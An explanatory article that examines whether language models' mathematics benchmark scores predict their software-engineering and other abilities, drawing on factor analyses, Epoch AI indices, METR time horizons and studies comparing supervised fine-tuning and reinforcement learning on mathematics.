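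The analysis needs a complete table of scores, which Epoch AI did not have. It kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, then filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. This step probably makes the benchmarks look more alike than they are. If a model has no SWE-bench score, the estimate may come from models with similar mathematics scores, which adds a link between mathematics and software scores that nobody measured. The second component explains only a small part of the other half of the variation, and the rest still needs explaining.

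### One factor or several

Factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence, is closely related to principal component analysis. It separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. A test's "loading" is how strongly the test is linked to a factor. In a model with one factor, the loading is the correlation between the test and that factor.

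Early evidence suggested that language models' performance depends on several abilities. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 generation, on 27 tasks. They found that three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, together explained 82% of the variation. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, had a loading of 0.96 on reasoning and 0.04 on comprehension, while summarising news articles had loadings of −0.09 and 0.91. Reasoning and comprehension had a correlation of 0.51, which, combined with these loadings, implies a correlation of only about 0.4 between school mathematics and summarising.

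The three-factor result is closer to a single factor than it sounds. The average correlation between the 27 tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above the first principal component would have accounted for at least 58% of the variation. Burnell and colleagues then used rotation, a standard technique that redistributes the shared variation among several factors to make each easier to interpret. The three-factor model also fitted poorly, which is understandable with only 29 language models. It scored 0.70 on an index where social scientists usually want at least 0.90.

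Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. They used principal component analysis to summarize the models' scores on eight benchmarks with a few underlying components. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three for about 97%. The second component gave most weight to mathematics and coding together, and the third mainly reflected coding.

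Ruan and colleagues' study is more useful than most because it tested a prediction. They used simple benchmark scores from models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would do at agentic tasks, and the prediction was accurate. Simple benchmarks could therefore help predict performance on more practical work one model generation ahead. However, the prediction used a mixture of benchmarks, and programming ability mattered most, not mathematics.

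A more recent analysis is by Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They used 156 models and ten benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. In a model with a single factor, the expected correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. This makes it possible to estimate how AIME 2025, the mathematics contest with a loading of 0.870, should relate to the others:

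| Benchmark | Loading | Implied correlation with AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 0.943 | 0.82 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 0.926 | 0.81 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 0.875 | 0.76 |
| Terminal Bench (tasks on a command line) | 0.834 | 0.73 |
| τ-Bench (conversations with customers) | 0.818 | 0.71 |

The correlation weakens as the tests become more like jobs, although 0.71 is still high. Squaring it gives 0.50, so AIME scores would account for about half of the variation in how well models deal with customers.

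The choice of tests affects how general such a factor looks. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the test-taker completes a pattern. When the patterns were images, the correlation between a model's score and its average on standard benchmarks was only 0.09. This figure is rough because it comes from just ten models, but it suggests that the factor looks general partly because models are tested mostly on text.

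### What a shared trend does to a correlation

All these studies pool models from different dates. For the invented developers A, B and C, pooling alone changed the correlation from −1 to 0.8. A simple model shows how large this effect can be.

Suppose a model's mathematics score is T + e₁ and its office work score is T + e₂. T is the part due to the release date, with variance τ² across the models in the sample. The parts e₁ and e₂ are independent of T and of each other, and each has variance σ². The two scores share only T, so their covariance is τ². Each has a total variance of τ² + σ², and the correlation is therefore

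r = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Scores vary greatly with release date in a sample that runs from very old models to very new ones. If τ² = 9 and σ² = 1, the correlation is 9/10 = 0.9. Among models released at about the same time, τ² might be only 0.25, which lowers the correlation to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. Apart from the effect of release date, the skills are unrelated in both samples. Yet the model that is better at mathematics is also better at office work about 86% of the time in the first sample and about 56% of the time in the second. The second figure is more relevant to buyers, who nearly always choose among models of similar date.

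Epoch AI warns that the correlations in its data can depend on the range of models each benchmark covers. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, and its correlations with other benchmarks may be lower for that reason alone.

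Removing the effect of the date tests whether the trend alone explains the correlation. If it does, most of the correlation should disappear. If the skills also share a factor besides the date, with variance γ², the correlation among models of the same date is γ²/(γ² + σ²), so much of it should remain.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, ran this test on 19 models and five benchmarks: GSM8K, the harder mathematics set MATH, the short programming exercises of HumanEval, GPQA Diamond, and the general knowledge test MMLU. Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores against release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date explained from 47% of the variation on GSM8K to 72% on GPQA Diamond, but all ten correlations between the remaining distances were still positive. The first component's share of the variation fell from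 90% to 77%, which corresponds to a fall in the average correlation from about 0.87 to 0.71.

So the trend makes the correlations larger but doesn't fully explain them. Mathematics and programming remained especially closely linked, with a correlation of 0.90 between GSM8K and HumanEval after the adjustment. The correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond was only 0.47, even though both are supposed to test reasoning.

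Krakauer also analysed models by release period. The first component explained 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer interprets the drop as the start of specialisation, with developers at first mostly enlarging similar models and later trying different approaches. That is plausible, but seven models per period is a very small sample. Only four models released after September 2024 had complete scores, too few for any firm conclusion about the reasoning models that followed.

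Krakauer also claims that getting better at one skill comes at the expense of another, but the evidence for this is weaker. The claim is based on the correlations that remain after subtracting the first component, which are mostly negative and average −0.24. A real trade-off isn't needed to explain them. The first component is close to a plain average of the five tests, so once it is subtracted, a model that scores above its average on some tests must score below it on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

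Some of the trend may remain in the scores after adjusting for date, because progress was not exactly linear. The benchmarks are also old and fairly easy, and none of them resembles a day's work. The result is good evidence that scores on mathematics and short coding exercises are correlated among models of similar date, but it provides very little evidence about how mathematics relates to office work.

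### Model size and unequal preparation

Models released at the same time can still differ greatly in size. Developers often release a large model together with a small, cheap version, and the large one is usually better at everything. Mathematics scores might then predict other scores because both reflect model size, which a user could often guess from the price.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) treats this as a problem of construct validity, a term from psychology for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns collected scores for 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from evaluating logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of parameters. If one task were used to predict which of two models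 does better on another, the prediction would be right roughly 73% of the time at the first correlation and 67% at the second.

According to Kearns, earlier factor studies ignored model size, and their strongest factors partly measured it. Data from Burnell and colleagues give this some support. The logarithm of model size correlated at 0.70 with their comprehension factor and at 0.51 with their reasoning factor, which contains the mathematics tests. Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, uses size to help predict a few underlying abilities, then uses those abilities to predict scores, allowing for error at both stages. After accounting for complexity, it fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and it no longer produced one dominant factor. It also predicted scores on tasks Kearns had held back better than the method of Ruan and colleagues did.

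Size is a different kind of confounder from date. Larger models are better at both mathematics and other work, so the mathematics score is a sound guide for choosing between a large model and a small one. It is less useful for choosing between two flagship models of similar size. The relevant figure there is the remaining correlation of 0.48, which is low enough that the model with the higher mathematics score could easily be worse at other work.

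Differences in preparation can also distort rankings in the opposite direction, hiding a relationship that exists. One developer may have trained its model on thousands of problems resembling a benchmark, while another may have used none. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, removed this difference by giving every model the same extra training before each test. They trained a separate copy of each of 61 models on practice material for each of 24 benchmarks, 1,464 copies in all.

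Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without the extra training, τ averaged 0.52, which means the same order for about 76% of model pairs. With it, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first principal component's share of the variance in scores rose from 70% to 86%, and to 93% among Qwen models alone, so the scores became almost one-dimensional.

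Mathematics followed the general pattern but remained somewhat separate from the other subjects. Its average agreement with medical questions rose from 0.59 to 0.77, and with physics, biology and chemistry from 0.54 to 0.66. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Some of the original disagreement, even within mathematics, evidently came from differences in what the models had been trained on.

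This result from Zhang and colleagues supports a version of the deep view, but it shows which models would do well after suitable training, and most users don't train a model further. The study is more useful to a firm that plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents than to one that only buys a subscription.

The wide range of model sizes in the sample also makes a single dimension likely. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a 200-fold difference, and the first component rose with pre-training compute. Ruan and colleagues likewise found that, within a model family, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The result would be more convincing if equal preparation also produced this agreement among models of similar size, especially the leading commercial models, which outsiders often cannot fine-tune freely. Most of the 24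 benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, so the study did not examine long practical tasks.

### How well scores predict METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon allows a more direct comparison with practical work in software. Ho and colleagues took the models for which METR had published a horizon, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and tested it on the other 40%. They repeated this with individual benchmarks in place of the composite:

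| Predictor | R² on the models held back |
|---|---|
| Composite of 38 benchmarks | 0.85 |
| FrontierMath | 0.97 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.75 |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Below 0 |

An R² below 0 means that the predictions were worse than guessing the average for every model. Only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, so the test rested on about four models, and Ho and colleagues suspect that the 0.97 is an accident of the small sample. The table is therefore weak evidence that research mathematics predicts software work almost perfectly while a software benchmark does not predict it at all. Another 20 benchmarks had fewer than five models in common with METR, too few to test. The composite is the safer predictor, because it had about twice as many models as any of the single benchmarks that beat it, and because errors in one of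 its tests partly cancel those in another.

The fitted line is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

This gives a horizon of just under 4 minutes for GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, and about three hours for GPT-5. METR's estimate for GPT-4 is also about 4 minutes. However, both capabilities and horizons rose steadily over these years, and Ho and colleagues chose the test models at random from the same period, so release date alone might have predicted the horizons nearly as well. The R² of 0.85 therefore supports using the composite to track progress over time, but it is not evidence that the composite can predict which of two models released in the same month will be better at software.

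The time horizon is an estimate, and its scale is uneven. METR's original method assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. For tasks that take a person t minutes, the logarithm of a model's odds of success is a − b × log₂ t. The horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, t = 2^(a/b). For a = 5 and b = 1, this is 32 minutes, and the model would succeed on 88% of 8-minute tasks and 12% of tasks that take just over two hours.

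Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models by fitting a flexible curve to the relationship between human time and difficulty. Difficulty rose almost evenly for most task lengths but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted successes and failures on held-out tasks better than a straight line did.

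Many models of 2023 and 2024 had time horizons in the flat stretch, where a slight difference in ability can look like a large difference in working time. A mathematics benchmark that measured these models perfectly could therefore still appear to predict their horizons badly. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. And because a program scores every task, a high correlation between mathematics scores and time horizons would not show how well mathematics predicts work that only a person can judge.

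## Where mathematics and software engineering rank models differently

In late 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI released leading models 17 days apart. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, and GPT-5.2 scored 32%. But Claude Opus 4.5 led on SWE-bench Verified, with 77% to GPT-5.2's 74%. Both pairs of scores come from Epoch AI, which also rated the two models similarly on its general index, at 152 and 155.

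The mathematics gap is much better established than the software gap. Tier 4 has only about 40 problems, but a score of 5% means about two solved and 32% means about 13, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so three percentage points is a difference of 15 tasks. Chance alone could produce that, and about 80 of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. The comparison therefore shows that two models of the same date can be about equally good at repairing software while one is far better at research mathematics, but it doesn't show that Claude was the better programmer.

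### The second principal component

Greg Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI looked for patterns of this kind in the benchmark data of late 2025. The second principal component is uncorrelated with the first, so a model's position on it shows where the model is unusually strong or weak for its general level. These benchmarks had the largest weights:

| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office jobs in a simulated software company | 0.42 |
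| OSUniverse | Complex jobs on a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Everyday jobs on a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a falling ball will land | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research mathematics | −0.26 |

Burnham first interpreted this component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision" and perhaps bad at mathematics too. A colleague who saw the table said the pattern was Claude, and Burnham named the component "Claudiness". The five models with the highest values were two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest were GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GPT-4o.

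Mathematics plays only a small part in this component. A benchmark's share of the component is the square of its weight. The four agentic tests account for 54%, the two vision tests for 20%, and FrontierMath Tier 4 for 7%. SWE-bench Verified and the mock AIME are missing from the table because their weights were even smaller. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are probably at their end of the component because they were poor at agentic tasks and fairly good with images. Research mathematics can't explain their position, because they were hopeless at it. So the component mostly separates models that can operate a computer over many steps from models that can't, an ability related to programming skill but not identical to it.

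The second component may also be partly noise. Even random data has a largest component, so Burnham generated random tables of the same shape and compared the sizes of their components with the real ones. The first real component was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. Burnham also estimated missing scores, and the estimates for a Claude model may often have been based on other Claude models, which would make models in the same family look more alike than their measured scores show. Burnham takes the second component seriously mainly because it matches what Anthropic was known to be working on.

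### Separate indices for mathematics and software

Epoch AI has since built a more direct comparison, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. To calculate the Math-ECI and SWE-ECI, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only its scores on mathematics benchmarks or only its scores on software benchmarks. A model needs scores on at least two benchmarks in a subject to get a value. A model with a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general ECI of 160, but worse on other benchmarks.

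Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that most generations of Claude models scored higher in software engineering than on the general Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and lower in mathematics. The software advantage persisted in recent models, but the gap in mathematics narrowed. The mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general ECI.

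In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on the general index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Lee gives Astra a mathematics score of 170, four points above its general score. Its software score is 164, two points below its general score. Claude Fable 5.1 has a software score of 167, three points above its general score.

The index measures difficulty by how well other language models do, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 164 in software means only that its lead over other models is smaller there than in mathematics. It doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra is better at mathematics than at programming in the way that a person might be. The indices also can't show whether AI is advancing faster in mathematics or in software, because Epoch AI scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

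The scaling can distort comparisons between subjects in another way. The two models that fix the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, were at opposite ends of the second component. Suppose their true software scores were 132 and 148. Rescaling would stretch the 16 points between them to 20, so a new model with a true software score of 160 would appear at 130 + 28 × 20/16 = 165, five points too high. The order of the models within software would stay the same, because the stretching affects them all alike. Comparing two models in software is therefore safer than comparing one model's software score with its mathematics score.

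### How large a three-point gap is

Claude Fable 5.1's three-point lead in software is 15% of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. It is also equal to between two and three months of progress at the recent pace of the general index. According to Epoch AI, the record on that index rose from 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to 162.5 in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, or about 1.2 points a month.

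A difference of that size could still matter to a user. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, and also holds for the software index, a model that scores three points higher would be able to complete tasks about one and a half times as long.

The larger problem is that the scores are uncertain. The general index puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9, or about three points either way. Intervals for a single subject are probably wider because they are based on fewer benchmarks. Some of the error, such as a wrong estimate of a benchmark's difficulty, affects all models, so the difference between two models is more certain than their separate intervals suggest. Even so, a three-point lead on one index is only modest evidence that Claude Fable 5.1 was better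 at programming.

### Disagreement among software benchmarks

OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra at its release as the best model for software engineering to date. The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* give some support to this, but the leader depends on the test. All figures are percentages:

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE | FrontierCode Extended | FrontierCode Main |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
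| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6 | 57.9 | 74.1 | 64.5 | 53.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 55.8 | 67.4 | 63.6 | 50.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8 | 44.5 | 69.9 | 64.9 | 53.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 | 37.3 | 72.7 | 60.6 | 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2 | 52.6 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 53.4 |

Claude Opus 5 is last in mathematics by almost ten points but second on two of the four software tests. Across the five models, the rank correlation between Tier 4 and software is about 0.6 on Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode Extended, and close to zero on DeepSWE and FrontierCode Main. Five models are too few for a reliable estimate, and some of the scores are very close, with the top three on FrontierCode Main within 0.2 points of each other. But a customer in September 2026 would have been choosing between these models, and their mathematics scores would have been a poor basis for that choice.

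Software test results also depend on who runs the tests and how. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% on DeepSWE and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7%. When Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ran the same test, GPT-6 Astra scored 68% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72%. For FrontierCode, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra written advice on keeping its code tidy and following each project's conventions, similar to the advice the model receives in OpenAI's own programming tool.

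Combining tests only partly helps. On the version of Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index that OpenAI quotes, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 68.1 to 67.0. In Artificial Analysis's own report of 9 September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tie for first place at 62, and Claude Opus 5 scores 60. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, and Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's, Claude Code. The scores therefore measure a model together with the software around it. Programmers buy that combination, but a difference between two scores may have nothing to do with the models' underlying skill.

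The same contrast has appeared in newer models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models released in November on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance, chip design and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%, but the researchers judged it bad at software engineering. Each field had only about 19 tasks on average, so a result for one field is less certain than the overall ranking. Still, the tasks were different from those in Epoch AI's index, and the results pointed to the same weakness in OpenAI's models.

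### Claude's rise on FrontierMath

Claude models' weakness in mathematics disappeared in the first half of 2026, which suggests that it was not a lasting consequence of how Anthropic builds them. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, against about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.5, released six and a half months earlier than Fable 5, had scored under 10%.

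Correcting FrontierMath's faulty problems does not explain the rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 also scored its 5% on the corrected version. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

General progress explains much of Claude's gain on Tier 4. In the formula behind the index, each extra point of capability adds a fixed amount to a model's log-odds of solving a problem, ln(p/(1 − p)). Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general ECI rose from 155 to 162 and its Tier 4 score rose from 32% to 83%. Its log-odds therefore rose from −0.75 to 1.59, or about 0.33 per ECI point. Claude's general ECI rose by about 10.5 points from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5. At OpenAI's rate, this would have raised Claude's log-odds from −2.94 to about 0.56, and its Tier 4 score from 5% to a little over 60%.

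On this rough estimate, about two thirds of the increase would have happened even if Claude had stayed as weak in mathematics, relative to its general level, as it was before. The other third came from Claude getting better at mathematics relative to its general level. On the index, Claude went from three or four points behind OpenAI's models of the same general level to about level with them. This change is real, but much smaller than the jump from 5% to 88% makes it look. The estimate is especially sensitive to the first score, because one more problem solved by Claude Opus 4.5 would have raised that score from 5% to 7%.

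Claude kept its advantage in software as its mathematics improved. Claude Fable 5.1 matched its predecessor's Tier 4 score and had the higher SWE-ECI of the two leading models in September. A developer can evidently improve a model's mathematics a great deal without making it worse at software engineering, so the profile of late 2025 did not result from an unavoidable trade-off.

It is less clear that Anthropic chose the new profile, and its publicity gives mixed evidence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents Fable 5.2 as a model for coding, finance and the sciences, but also reports that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The formal proof is also a large piece of code, so skill in software may have helped the models write it.

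Anyone who judges models by their mathematics scores can correct for a developer's known habits, but the correction goes out of date quickly. In December 2025 it was reasonable to assume that a Claude model was better at software than its mathematics score implied, but six months later that assumption would have been much less useful. Tier 4 is also becoming less useful for comparing the leading models, because the best score on it has now reached 100%.

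### Four abilities in place of one

A statistical model from the beginning of September 2026 takes the idea of separate skills further. It gives every language model four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, where the ECI has one. Each benchmark has four weights, a₁ to a₄, which determine how much each ability counts, as well as a difficulty d and a score c that guessing would earn. The expected score is

c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d),

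where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. Because the abilities are added together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

An invented example shows how this can reverse rankings. Suppose that only two abilities matter and guessing earns nothing. Model X has abilities of 2 and 1, and model Y has abilities of 1 and 2. A mathematics test weights the abilities by 2 and 0.5 and has a difficulty of 4. Model X is expected to score σ(4 + 0.5 − 4), or 62%, and model Y σ(2 + 1 − 4), or 27%. On a software test with the same difficulty but the opposite weights, the expected scores swap. In an index with only one ability, the two models would have to be rated equal, and both differences would count as noise.

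The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

- Fluid intelligence: the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and the falling balls of VPCT
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning: questions on chemistry and biology, GPQA and FrontierMath
- Agentic capabilities: the Remote Labor Index, SWE-bench Pro and a third benchmark of long tasks
- Legacy question answering: older tests, most of them saturated

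In this model, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro depend mainly on different abilities, which supports the view that mathematics and software are partly separate skills. The model also groups research mathematics with tests that reward broad factual knowledge, and software with freelance work. If this grouping is right, a software benchmark should predict how well a language model will do on a freelance project better than FrontierMath does.

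However, two abilities can be distinct and still closely correlated, as height and weight are in people. Models that rank high in mathematics may still tend to rank high in software engineering.

The four abilities are also estimated from very little data. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, or about six for each test-taker. Many combinations of abilities and weights fit these scores equally well, and the researchers' first attempts gave different abilities each time they ran the calculation. They got consistent results only after assuming that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last. Where a recent model has few scores, its estimated abilities depend heavily on the second assumption, so the method could easily miss a change in the developer's priorities.

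Four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than one did, and the two assumptions accounted for only about a tenth of the improvement. But the test-takers included nine groups of people as well as language models. Most people find ARC-AGI easy and do little better than chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can fit both. Some of the improvement must come from separating people from models, and it is unclear how much comes from separating one language model from another.

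A simpler analysis from spring 2026 gives another reason not to rely on the exact grouping. It grouped 27 benchmarks by how similarly models performed on them relative to the average. It put FrontierMath with METR's time horizon and a test of making software run faster, but not with GPQA or contest mathematics. The most likely reason is that all three are recent, difficult tests that older models fail. It also separated SWE-bench Verified from a version of the same benchmark that limits models to a command line. If nearly identical tests can fall into different groups, the separation between FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro may also be partly accidental.

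The four-ability model also predates GPT-6 Astra by a few days, so it has no data on Astra's six-point difference between the mathematics and software indices. Its forecasts became outdated quickly too. It projected that AI would match human experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in the ARC-AGI series, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

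## Whether training on mathematics improves other skills

Training a model only on mathematics usually improves its other kinds of reasoning somewhat. Its performance on ordinary language tasks sometimes improves and sometimes gets much worse, depending on the training method.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers have two main ways of teaching mathematics to a model that has already learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model solutions to imitate:

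1. Collect problems with known answers.
2. Have a stronger model, called the teacher, write a solution to each.
3. Discard the solutions whose final answer is wrong.
4. Go through each remaining solution token by token (a token is a word or part of one), adjusting the model so that the next token becomes more probable.

Reinforcement learning (RL) instead rewards the model's own successful attempts. In mathematics, the model attempts each problem several times, and a program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

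In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets a weight that determines how much training raises or lowers its probability. The weight is the attempt's reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. Suppose a right attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one has a weight of −0.58. If all the attempts are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero, so the model learns only from problems that it solves some of the time.

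### One model trained in both ways

In the best-known study of transfer, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues first audited more than 20 reasoning models trained by other developers. By their measure, all nine SFT models in the main comparison had become worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions, while five of six RL models had become better at them.

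The audit's comparison of SFT and RL was not fair, however, because seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that already followed instructions well, while all six RL models started from base models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 80.0% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and an SFT model built on it scored 47.7%. The base version scored 47.4%, and an RL model built on it scored 48.4%. The two trained models scored about the same, but the SFT model's score had dropped sharply because it started much higher.

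Huan and colleagues removed this problem with a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The SFT copy imitated long solutions by a larger Qwen model, and the RL copy received only a reward for correct answers. These were the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Task | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
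| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | Mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
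| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Spotting false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The first four tests form the mathematics group, the next four "other reasoning" and the last four "non-reasoning". To summarise the results, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. For each benchmark, one divides the gain by the base model's score, and then averages these relative gains within each group. The index is

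TI = 100 × (average relative gain outside mathematics) / (average relative gain in mathematics).

For the RL model, the average relative gains are:

- Mathematics: (42.7/13.0 + 28.7/9.3 + 27.4/60.4 + 5.9/27.9) / 4 = 1.76
- Other reasoning: (15.1/42.6 + 10.9/29.7 + 54.7/10.7 + 2.6/37.6) / 4 = 1.48

The index for other reasoning is therefore 84%, but the paper reports 79.6. It also reports the RL model's average score on the four other reasoning tests as 60.0, although the four scores average 51.0.

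A bigger problem is that nearly all of this transfer comes from ACPBench. Its relative gain is 5.11, and the other three add up to only 0.79. The base model scored 10.7% on what was a multiple-choice test, so it probably often failed to give an answer in the required form. A third copy, which imitated short solutions and improved much less in mathematics, also reached 69.3% on ACPBench. Learning how to present an answer would explain this better than learning to plan would. CoQA has a similar effect on the non-reasoning group, because the base model scored only 10.0% there. Leaving out these two tests gives a different picture:

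| Transferability Index, in per cent | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasoning | 86 | 84 |
| Other reasoning without ACPBench | −0.5 | 15 |
| Non-reasoning | −41 | 29 |
| Non-reasoning without CoQA | −37 | 5 |

The conclusion that RL transfers better than SFT still holds, although on other reasoning tasks the two methods are level if ACPBench is included. The claim that RL on mathematics broadly improves a model is now much weaker. Outside reasoning, RL's main advantage was that it did little harm.

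The 15% is probably too low, because the index also exaggerates the gains on the two AIME exams, where the base model scored about 10%. In percentage points, the RL model gained on average 26 in mathematics, 9.5 on the three other reasoning tests and 4 on the three non-reasoning tests. The 11-point gain in programming is the most relevant to practical work, even though the training contained only mathematics problems.

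The SFT model's collapse may also be partly due to a failure to produce usable answers. Guessing whether statements are true would score about 50% on HaluEval, but the model scored 2.3%. In one example, Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email in a response that repeated the request first. The SFT model deliberated about the instructions for more than 3,000 tokens without writing the email. The RL model wrote a normal letter, although it left out the required double angle brackets around the title. This kind of failure makes the SFT model less useful in practice, but the model may not have lost the ability to write an email.

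### Five ways of teaching mathematics

Other training choices matter besides the one between SFT and RL. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested RL, three kinds of SFT, and continued pretraining, in which a model continues learning to predict text, using mathematical material. They compared each model with a similar one that had not had the mathematical training.

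| Method | Model | General reasoning tests improved |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | DeepSeekMath | 6 of 8 |
| Continued pretraining | Rho-Math | 4 of 8 |
| SFT on questions from mathematics, science and engineering | MAmmoTH2 | 4 of 8 |
| SFT on short solutions in words | Math-CoT SFT | 2 of 8 |
| SFT on short solutions with program code | Math-PoT SFT | 2 of 8 |
| SFT on long solutions | LIMO | 6 of 6 |
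| RL | Qwen2.5-32B-SimpleRL | 3 of 4 |

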